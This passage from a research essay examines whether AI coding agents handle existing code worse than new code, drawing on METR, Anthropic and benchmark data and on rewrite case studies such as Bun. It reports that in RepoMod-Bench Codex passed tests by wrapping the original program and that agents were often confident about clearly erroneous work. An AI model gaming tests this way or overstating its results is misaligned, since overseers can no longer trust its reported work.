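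Estimates of time horizons are also uncertain for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the previous set of 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Changing the set of tasks in January also lowered METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the difference in speed between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon would have a range of about 12 to 62 hours. An apparent twofold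 gap between greenfield and brownfield horizons could therefore arise just because researchers timed faster people on the existing code.

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven guide to how hard an agent will find it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time. Between two and 30 minutes of human time, tasks got hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. As a result, going from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

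In METR's small experiment on its own repository, the maintainers' times fell in the flat part of Fithian's curve and the contractors' times in the steeper part, so the maintainers' times are a poor guide to how hard an agent would find each task. A study of the brownfield gap would therefore get more useful comparisons from tasks that take at least half an hour, and it should allow for a curved relationship when adjusting for human time.

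### Why research repositories are a poor stand-in for a lab's research stack

The repositories in these benchmarks are unusually easy to work with because researchers selected them to be. For AutoExperiment, Kim and colleagues picked papers that other people had already reproduced, with well-documented code that closely matched the text. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 papers and kept five. They then checked that the original method still gave roughly the published results when they put it back into the code. Benchmarks need such checks to be fair, but the checks exclude code that works for reasons nobody remembers.

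Most of these projects also run on little hardware. AutoExperiment used two consumer graphics cards, and ResearchGym allows one GPU for up to 24 hours. The main training run for SmolLM3 used about 276,000 GPU-hours, roughly 11,500 times ResearchGym's limit. An agent working on one GPU never has to split a matrix between machines, so it can't make the mistake with Muon's two rows. It also has less need to handle network congestion or checkpoints from different parallel layouts.

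A paper's repository usually has few users, and in a benchmark it has none. The agent can rename a file or reorder the data without breaking another team's work, and only has to keep the evaluation running. The graders check experimental results, not whether a maintainer would accept the change or whether next month's project could build on it. An agent could therefore do very well on these tests and still be a poor choice to change a data loader that forty people share.

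The benchmarks aren't easier than real work in every way, because they also leave out advantages such as colleagues who know the code.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with internal figures from two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons Naam extrapolates from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the difference to real work being messier. Existing code could be part of that mess, but so could vague goals, missing feedback and stricter standards for success. Because of these other possible causes, and because the benchmark horizons are extrapolated, the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from working on existing code.

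Larger experiments would make research benchmarks more realistic. OpenRSI, an early-stage project with university partners, is building tests in which agents try to improve on the methods behind real open models. One of its sample tasks uses 18,432 GPU-hours per run, 768 times ResearchGym's limit. At that scale, agents would face some of the problems of distributed training. But OpenRSI scores agents with fixed automatic checks, so it would also need to include other people's programs that depend on the code in order to test for hidden constraints.

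## What do AI labs report about agents working in their own codebases?

Agents write most of the code at Anthropic and finish most of the open-ended engineering tasks that staff give them. Much of a lab's engineering involves changing existing software, so this is good evidence that agents can do a lot of brownfield work. It doesn't show whether they are worse at brownfield work than greenfield work, because Anthropic's main figures combine the two. METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to. So even if agents are worse at brownfield work, this hasn't prevented AI from speeding up research there, although it may have limited the speedup.

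Nearly all of this evidence comes from one company, and other labs' code may be easier or harder to change. Naam's figures for OpenAI and Google can't isolate the effect of old code.

### Lines of merged code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic counts the merged lines it can trace to Claude. This misses some of Claude's work, and other programs generate some of the remaining code automatically, so people probably wrote less than 20%. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is more relevant to brownfield work because it leaves out many small programs that nobody else depends on.

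The typical engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic considers the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it doesn't account for the quality of the code. Kwa converts the increase into a researcher uplift of more than 2x, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025.

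A line count also doesn't distinguish a new module from a risky edit to an old one. The ten-line change to the shared data loader would barely affect the total, while a dashboard that nobody needs might add 2,000 lines. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, half in new modules and half in edits to existing code. The table shows two ways the total could have risen eightfold.

| Lines merged per day | 2024 | AI helps only with new code | AI helps equally with both |
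|---|---|---|---|
| New modules | 50 | 750 | 400 |
| Edits to existing code | 50 | 50 | 400 |
| Total | 100 | 800 | 800 |

Anthropic's two figures are consistent with people still making every difficult edit by hand. If Claude wrote 80% of the 800 lines, the other 160 would still be more than the engineer merged in 2024. This is unlikely, though, because some staff have stopped programming altogether. One employee reported writing no code for about five months.

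### Success on open-ended tasks

Claude's success rate on tasks is better evidence than how much code it writes. Anthropic sorts its staff's Claude Code sessions by difficulty: trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. Open-ended problems have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude succeeded on 76% of them in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier.

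Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Anthropic also finds that over the past year, staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often, including on the hardest tasks.

At least some of these tasks are brownfield work. Anthropic's example of an open-ended problem is an upgrade that crashed its training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster, and Claude did in about two hours what Anthropic says would normally take two to three days.

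By the earlier formula, if every failure came from missing at least one of ten independent hidden constraints, a rise in success rate from 26% to 76% would mean that Claude's miss rate per constraint had fallen from about 13% to just under 3%. For comparison, the earlier illustration had a capable newcomer missing 10% of constraints and a maintainer missing 2%. Open-ended tasks also fail for other reasons, such as a misunderstood goal, so Claude's real miss rate could have changed by much more or much less.

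The judge probably also fails to detect some of the constraints that agents miss. It evaluates only the session, so a change that works at first but corrupts another team's results a month later still counts as a success. A session that introduced a bug like the seed bug in SmolLM3 would have looked successful.

Engineers also choose which tasks to give Claude. If they keep the riskiest edits for themselves, the success rate overstates how well Claude handles existing code. The rate can also understate Claude's progress if engineers give it harder work as it improves. Anthropic acknowledges that changes in workload can affect the rates in the short term, but doesn't say how the mix of old and new code has changed.

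A change can also work but leave the code harder to maintain. Anthropic's staff don't fully agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many believe it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. Anthropic expected it to be better than human code within a year. If the staff are right, agents are making the codebase larger, but not harder to change per line. These are impressions, however, and reviewers who knew who wrote each change may have judged it differently from METR's maintainers, who didn't know.

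### Code review

Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck now that staff produce much more code. An engineer who spent an hour a day on review in 2024 would need eight hours to read eight times as many lines with the same care. The alternatives are to read less carefully, let changes wait, or automate part of the review.

Anthropic has begun to automate code review. A Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge them. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so the result is direct evidence that an agent can find some faults in existing software that skilled people overlook.

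The reviewer would still have missed the other two-thirds. Its usefulness also depends on how often it raises false alarms, because someone has to investigate each one. Incidents on a chat service are usually visible to users, so the result is weaker evidence about silent bugs in the research stack.

A review bottleneck could be a symptom of the brownfield gap. If agents often broke other teams' programs, reviewers would have to examine each change closely, and unmerged changes would pile up even if most sessions looked successful. But changes could also pile up because agents write a lot of good code. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on how long reviewers spend on each kind of change and how often they find a serious problem.

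Heavy use of agents may also leave engineers with less understanding of their own systems. One Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". A single remark is weak evidence, but it illustrates how quickly a new codebase can acquire hidden constraints. If an agent made a design choice and nobody recorded the reason, the next engineer may have no colleague who can explain it.

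### Execution and research judgment

Anthropic finds the largest gains on tasks whose goal someone has already set. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

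This is an easy kind of work on existing code because the program is small, the checks define what counts as correct, and no other team relies on the program. Anthropic also warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is and that real training runs wouldn't speed up as much.

Agents have also completed a more open-ended research project. In April 2026, Anthropic asked a group of them to investigate whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment.

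The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The method may work only on small models, in which case the failure has nothing to do with existing code. But a lab usually has to add a finding to its main training system to benefit from it, and this experiment doesn't test whether agents could do that.

Anthropic tested models' judgment partly on debugging existing systems. It collected 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher took an unhelpful direction, for example while working out why a training run kept crashing. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, released about five months later, the figure was 64%.

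These percentages overstate how well the models compare with researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative than the comparison with researchers.

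Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, states that the model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". The comparison includes engineers, so Anthropic's claim that people's remaining advantage is in choosing goals may apply to most tasks but not to the hardest engineering, where a brownfield gap would probably be largest.

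METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release in November and considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The main evidence was information from Anthropic and the model's performance on a task in which models try to speed up the training of a small language model. That kind of test has the same limitations as Anthropic's own speed test.

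The software migrations mentioned in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) are more relevant to old systems. A migration moves working software to a new language, library or platform and usually has to preserve what it does. If engineers couldn't have completed these projects without the model, the model was better than people at part of the work, as Claude may have been with the 800 fixes. Migrations also suit agents because they involve many similar edits and the old version shows what the new one should do. When an agent replaces an optimiser, the old code is less useful as a guide because the new method is meant to behave differently.

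### Staff surveys

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people across its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the tools people build only because AI makes them easy to build.

Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimated how much AI helped them. An error as large as the one in METR's first trial wouldn't eliminate a fourfold gain, but nobody knows whether errors grow with the gains. Each answer also combines all of a person's work into one figure, so someone who gained tenfold on new tools and nothing on the research stack could give the same answer as someone who gained fourfold on both.

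METR had more serious objections to an earlier and much smaller survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied mainly on their answers to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Such a researcher has to learn and change the company's code, so a reliable answer would have been indirect evidence about brownfield work.

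METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several problems with the survey:

- The lowest answer that people could choose was a chance of less than 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%.
- The wording may have encouraged low answers. The survey announced that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see".
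- Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't follow up in the same way with people whose answers implied less risk.
- One of those five never directly answered the question afterwards, but Anthropic counted that person as a no, as METR explains in the summary of its original review.

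METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five respondents, although it had only summaries of the conversations. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but mainly because of METR's own tests and because there were no reports that the model had automated a field. It advised Anthropic to survey more people, let them answer with any percentage, and track measures such as algorithmic efficiency.

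METR also argued that AI could speed up progress dramatically without automating all of AI research. For example, people could still choose the direction while AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results. By the same reasoning, agents that can't safely change the oldest parts of a lab's research stack can't replace every engineer, but they may still make the lab much faster if those changes take up little of its time.

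### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to late October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but METR didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

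METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. The table gives the estimates as multiples of the earlier rate.

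| Basis of the estimate | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 | 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Anthropic's index, analysed in other ways | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index with all developers' models included | 1.4 | – |

The range of 1.5 to 2.8 is a 95% confidence interval, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole increase. The choice of method matters more, and under the least favourable one, progress has hardly sped up. The estimate is lower when all developers are included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

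METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because of this research acceleration. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, the same calculation gives 1.24 to 2.6.

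The index is useful evidence about the bottleneck argument because it measures what Anthropic's research produces. If people had to make every difficult change to the research stack, and other work usually had to wait for those changes, AI could hardly have raised the pace this much. Either agents already make many of the changes, or researchers can often proceed without them. But a gap between agents' greenfield and brownfield abilities could still be slowing research. An acceleration of 1.7 is much smaller than the fourfold gain in output that staff reported, and limited compute, slow review, poor judgment and trouble with old code could each explain part of the difference.

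METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions could come soon. Those parts of training probably involve some of the lab's most heavily used software, so this finding best fits a remaining brownfield gap, although it fits a lack of research judgment equally well.

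According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that code review has become a bottleneck, because a process can slow work down while the pace still rises. METR's finding is evidence against the idea that old code imposes a hard limit in the near term.

Readers can't check whether or how METR considered old code. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. The material METR saw but couldn't describe included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,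 points out that the redactions cover the analysis behind the finding about bottlenecks. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR disclosed other limits on its independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It took no payment for the assessment, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that it is funded by donations. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

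Outside access was still valuable because Anthropic's public statements had been more definite than its private ones. Its public August report described the speedup from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just under two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

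The factor of two matters because Anthropic's policy uses it as a warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a lab crosses the threshold when its overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, believes that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It says that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold, but that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

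Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold of doubling the lab's earlier pace. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes that decision. The estimated speedups are so close to two, and so uncertain, that people can accept the same data and still disagree about whether the model crossed the threshold. Their disagreement is little evidence about how well agents work on old code, since a lab could double its pace with or without a brownfield gap.

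### Measuring old and new code separately

Anthropic could probably estimate its own brownfield gap from records it already keeps. The change history shows when each file first appeared, who has edited it and which other programs use it. Anthropic could use this to divide Claude Code sessions into those that mainly create new files and those that mainly edit old, widely used ones, then compare success rates at the same level of difficulty.

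It would also need to follow each change after the session ended, for example by measuring the share of changes that engineers had to reverse or repair within three months. That would catch some of the hidden constraints that the agent and the judge both missed, but not the silent bugs that nobody traces. Changes that people wrote before 2025 could serve as a baseline. If agents' edits to old code needed repair twice as often as their new code, but the same had been true of people's edits, there would be no brownfield gap.

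The comparison would still need some random assignment, because engineers may give agents only the old-code tasks that look safe. A lab could pick a few hundred planned changes to its research stack and randomly assign the first attempt at each to an agent or an engineer. Reviewers would then assess the results without knowing who made each attempt. Anthropic already has the tasks, reviewers and computing power, so it would mainly need engineers to spend time doing by hand what they would now normally give to Claude.

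## Can labs make old systems easier for agents, or rewrite them?

Labs can probably make much of their old software easier for agents to change, and agents can now rewrite some very large programs outright. If a lab can remove the cause of a brownfield gap in a few weeks, the gap will barely delay research. The most reliable methods compare the new code's behaviour with the old code's. This comparison takes little compute for a data loader but a lot for training code whose faults appear only in a large run.

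### Instruction files and documentation

The simplest approach is to put what agents need to know in a text file in the repository, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which they read at the start of each session. This instruction file typically covers the project's layout, conventions, and build and test commands.

Instruction files can make agents faster. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's Codex recreate 124 small pull requests (100 lines or fewer) from 10 repositories, each with and without the repository's AGENTS.md file. The file cut the median running time by 29%, from 99 seconds to 70, and the median amount of text the agent generated by 17%. Lulla and colleagues didn't measure whether Codex's changes were correct.

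Instruction files seem to do little for success rates. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, which chance could explain. Files that agents had generated lowered it by about two points, also within chance. Both kinds made the agents roughly 20% more expensive to run. The agents did follow the instructions. For example, they used the tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But overviews of the repository didn't help them reach the right files sooner.

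*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found much the same in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without an instruction file and 56% with one, while Codex passed 59% and 57%. In the narrowly failed attempts that Khatri examined, the agents had usually made a design or implementation mistake that no fact in the file would have prevented. With so few tasks, though, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

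One file in Khatri's experiment did change how an agent worked. It included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished in about a quarter less time, although this result comes from only five tasks. The warning fits Osmani's advice to write down only what the code can't show.

These experiments are weak evidence about hidden constraints because they measured success with tests that don't cover those constraints. An instruction file could stop an agent from breaking another team's evaluation script without raising the agent's score. The bigger limitation is that people can only write down the constraints they know about.

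Agents can recover some of the missing knowledge. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* describes how the company used more than 100 agents to document an old Fortran program. They started with the functions that call no others, then moved on to the functions that call those, drawing on old PDFs as well as the code. Osmani recommends keeping a short memo from each investigation, with a source for every claim, so that the next agent doesn't have to repeat it. At a lab that keeps most of its code in one repository, as OpenAI did, an agent could also search for every program that reads the data loader's output. It might find the script that relies on the order of the documents, even if nobody on the loader's team knows about it.

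### Characterisation tests

A characterisation test records what a program does now, whether or not that is what it should do. The programmer Michael Feathers devised a five-step recipe, which the blog post *empirical characterization testing* (2025) quotes. For the old data loader, it would go like this:

1. Run the loader by itself on a few small files.
2. Write a test that expects an obviously wrong result, such as an empty list.
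3. Run the test. It fails, and the error message shows the real result, say documents 3, 1 and 2 in that order.
4. Replace the wrong result in the test with the real one, so that the test passes.
5. Repeat with other inputs, such as an empty file or one with unusual characters.

Suppose an agent adds duplicate removal. If the test files contain no duplicates, the output should stay exactly the same. If the agent's change reorders the documents, the test would fail before the evaluation script started producing wrong scores. The test works even if the person who wrote it didn't know about the script. This is its main advantage over an instruction file, which can only list known constraints.

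The test protects only what it records, so it would have passed if it had counted the documents and ignored their order. It also preserves bugs. In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers recalls fixing a bug and then hearing complaints from users who relied on the bug. He therefore suggests leaving odd behaviour in the tests until someone decides that it is wrong. But a characterisation test of SmolLM3's training code would have recorded the faulty starting values as correct.

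Agents can write these tests quickly, though not all of them are useful. In *AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring*, Smolić, Brčić and colleagues (2026) used AI models to write 382 tests for a commercial web application of about 19,000 lines, then had models reorganise the code, using the tests to check that its behaviour hadn't changed. Close to 40% of the tests the models wrote on their own ran the code without checking anything important. Smolić and colleagues found these by mutation testing, which means planting bugs in the code and seeing which tests detect them. The remaining tests covered 78% of the branches (the alternative paths a program can take) in the most important modules, leaving more than a fifth untested.

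Reaching the rest can be hard because some paths depend on conditions that ordinary inputs never produce. In *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues (2026) at American Express translated three programs into Java from COBOL, a language common in old banking systems. Their software searched automatically for inputs to reach new paths. When the search stalled, an agent opened a blocked path by making the same small edit to both the COBOL and Java versions, and the software checked that the two versions still behaved identically. This method covered 92% of the branches in a program resembling the company's own.

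Such tests do not work at all for some behaviour. *Managing the Stochastic* (2025) gives the example of race conditions, where the result depends on which of two processes finishes first, and recommends that a person examine them. A research stack that spreads work over thousands of GPUs has many places where race conditions can occur.

### How well agents rewrite whole programs

A lab could replace an old system instead of making it easier to change. Existing tests often can't check a rewrite, because they call the old program's internal functions by name. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing programs only from the outside. Each of its 21 programs takes typed commands or web requests, so a test can supply an input and check the output regardless of the language the program is written in. Li and colleagues adapted each project's own tests and confirmed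 that the original program passed them all.

The agent gets the original code and an empty folder, and has up to four hours to translate the program into another language. It never sees the tests. The table shows the average share of tests each agent passed, calculated from the results for individual programs.

| Lines in the original | Programs | Claude Code (Opus 4.5) | Codex (GPT-5.2) | OpenCode (Opus 4.5) | OpenCode (GPT-5.2) | All four |
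|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 3 | 100% | 67% | 99% | 100% | 91% |
| 10,000 to 50,000 | 6 | 79% | 65% | 57% | 67% | 67% |
| 50,000 or more | 12 | 20% | 4% | 20% | 17% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to the difficulty of keeping a consistent understanding of thousands of files. Many agents also stopped too early. The average run lasted between 16 and 39 minutes, depending on the agent, and Codex wrote only 773 lines to replace a 162,000-line code formatter. In one translation, a line count that was off by one was enough to make 96% of the tests fail.

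An early trial showed a weakness in testing only a program's external behavior. Codex passed 99.5% of the tests on ten programs, but for five of them it wrote a thin wrapper that ran the original program, and for two it relied on existing libraries. Li and colleagues then banned these shortcuts. A lab that accepted a rewrite because it passed the tests could likewise find that the new code still depended on the old system.

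The models are from late 2025, so the scores are out of date. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, reports that OpenAI's newest models are substantially better with COBOL and Fortran. The much larger rewrite of a program called Bun is stronger evidence of progress.

### Rewrites in practice

Bun runs JavaScript programs, including Claude Code, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of code from Zig into Rust in 11 days. The Zig code was two and a half times the size of the largest program in RepoMod-Bench. The translation would have cost $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, according to *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* (Gergely). Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have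 needed a year to do the same work.

Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Two other copies reviewed each piece of code, seeing only the change and not the author's reasoning. Bun's tests contain about a million checks and are written in a third language, so they worked on both the old and new versions. Sumner spent three hours planning the translation with Claude and most of the 11 days watching for problems and correcting the process. Sumner works for Anthropic, but heise's *AI Porting* provides independent evidence that the result was usable. It reports that Bun adopted the new code on May 14, nine days after Sumner said it would very probably be thrown away.

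Few old systems have tests like Bun's. Mistral's Fortran program, a 40,000-line simulator of underground reservoirs for a European energy company, had none. Mistral first added code to save the program's state at important points, so that agents could check whether the new C++ version calculated the same numbers. It then needed three attempts:

- Agents working alone for a week produced a version that ran, but it was essentially Fortran in C++ syntax, with the same tangled structure.
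- Teams of agents with separate roles wrote better code, but got stuck on bugs that nobody was there to solve.
- The approach that worked had a person guide the agents through one module at a time.

LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* (2026) describes a similar case involving 66,000 lines of web-interface code, some of it more than ten years old. Two senior engineers planned to use Claude Code to replace it in six weeks, but it took longer. They asked agents to list everything the old interface did, and each time they asked whether the list was complete, the agents found more. The plan grew from 22 stages to 34. The new version is about 39,000 lines and cost roughly $7,000 in AI use, not counting the engineers' pay or a year of preparation. In August 2026, LaunchDarkly's staff were using the new interface, but customers weren't yet.

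All three companies have a commercial interest in reporting success, so their accounts of failed attempts are more credible. Anthropic and Mistral sell AI models, and LaunchDarkly sells a tool for switching on new code for some users at a time, which it credits with making the project safe.

Research software is closer to an AI lab's problem. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) summarises eight projects, mostly in the life sciences, that ranged from routine maintenance to full translations. The teams used Codex, in some cases together with Claude Code. The agents usually produced a first version quickly, but unusual cases and small numerical differences took much longer to resolve. The agents were also often confident about work that contained clear errors, so the teams checked results against an existing tool or against simulated data with known answers. OpenAI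 concludes that checking agents' work is now the bottleneck. Its emphasis on the need for human judgment runs against its commercial interest, since it sells Codex.

In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon had Claude Code translate 12 features of a business system, about 36,000 lines, without human help. It took 59 minutes and cost $50. The new code reproduced 92% of the rules and database operations in simple features but only 47% in the two most complex ones. This suggests that nearly all the expense of a rewrite is in having people find and repair the errors.

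### Applying this to a research stack

These methods suit much of a research stack. A data loader, an evaluation script or a program that converts checkpoints should give the same output for the same input, so a lab can run the old and new versions side by side and compare their outputs. It can also check the new version against records of past training runs.

Training code is harder, because two correct versions can give slightly different results if they add numbers in a different order. A comparison therefore needs a tolerance loose enough to allow harmless differences but tight enough to catch real bugs. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that sets tolerances in advance and plants bugs to see whether the tests catch them. Comparing intermediate values, as TTrace does, is much more sensitive than comparing training curves.

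Some faults, such as network congestion, appear only at full scale, so the first large run on the new system is also its first full test. A lab can limit the risk by moving one project at a time and keeping the old system as a fallback, much as LaunchDarkly did, but it has to maintain both systems in the meantime.

Faithful translation may also leave the original problem in place. If a lab's training code is built on the assumption that each piece of a matrix can be updated separately, a perfect copy in another language will keep that assumption, and adding Muon will be just as hard. The lab needs to restructure the code, but the more it changes the structure, the fewer intermediate values it can compare between the old and new versions.

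The old system also keeps changing while agents replace it. Gergely says this is why rewrites usually overrun, because by the time engineers finish, there are new features to copy. Suppose a system has *L* lines, the team translates *v* lines a day, and colleagues change *c* lines a day that the team must translate again. The rewrite then takes *L* / (*v* − *c*) days. The table applies this formula to a system the size of Bun, using Sumner's estimate for the engineers and assuming 250 working days in a year.

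| Who translates | No changes | 1,000 lines change per day | 8,000 lines change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three engineers | 250 days | 469 days | Never finish |
| Agents | 11 days | 11.2 days | 13.2 days |

The last column is for a lab whose engineers have become eight times as productive by Anthropic's count of merged lines. At that pace, people working by hand would never catch up, while agents would need only two extra days. Fast agents therefore solve most of this problem if checking is also fast. If a lab needs a month-long training run before it trusts the new system, the old one will have changed by tens of thousands of lines in the meantime. Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* similarly warns that agents can finish such work in months, but that managing the change determines how fast the project goes.

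### Agent-written code as the next old system

One worry is that code that agents write quickly will become the next system that nobody understands. The rise in code complexity after open-source projects adopted agents suggests this could happen. *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code* (Constantin, 2026) adds further evidence, reporting that, according to the vendor DesignVerse, agents without special management used a firm's own code less than 60% of the time on legacy systems. When an agent writes a second version of something that already exists, a later fix to one version leaves the other unchanged. People duplicate code too, as OpenAI's half a dozen queue libraries show, but agents can do it faster.

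Rewrites can add to the problem when they are easy to make. OpenAI warns that they may split a tool's users among several similar versions, none of which has enough experts to maintain it. It advises giving every rewrite a clear owner and a maintenance plan. A single lab can probably avoid this split more easily than a scientific field can, because the lab can switch off the old version.

Agents can also leave better records than people usually do. Bun's rewrite produced a guide to how each pattern in the old code maps to the new, and a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner kept the new code close to the old so that engineers who knew one could navigate the other. If a rewrite takes days, a lab has less reason to keep a bad system for years. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists several companies that have recently rewritten large products,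 including GitHub, which moved the software behind its Copilot agent to about 800,000 lines of Rust.

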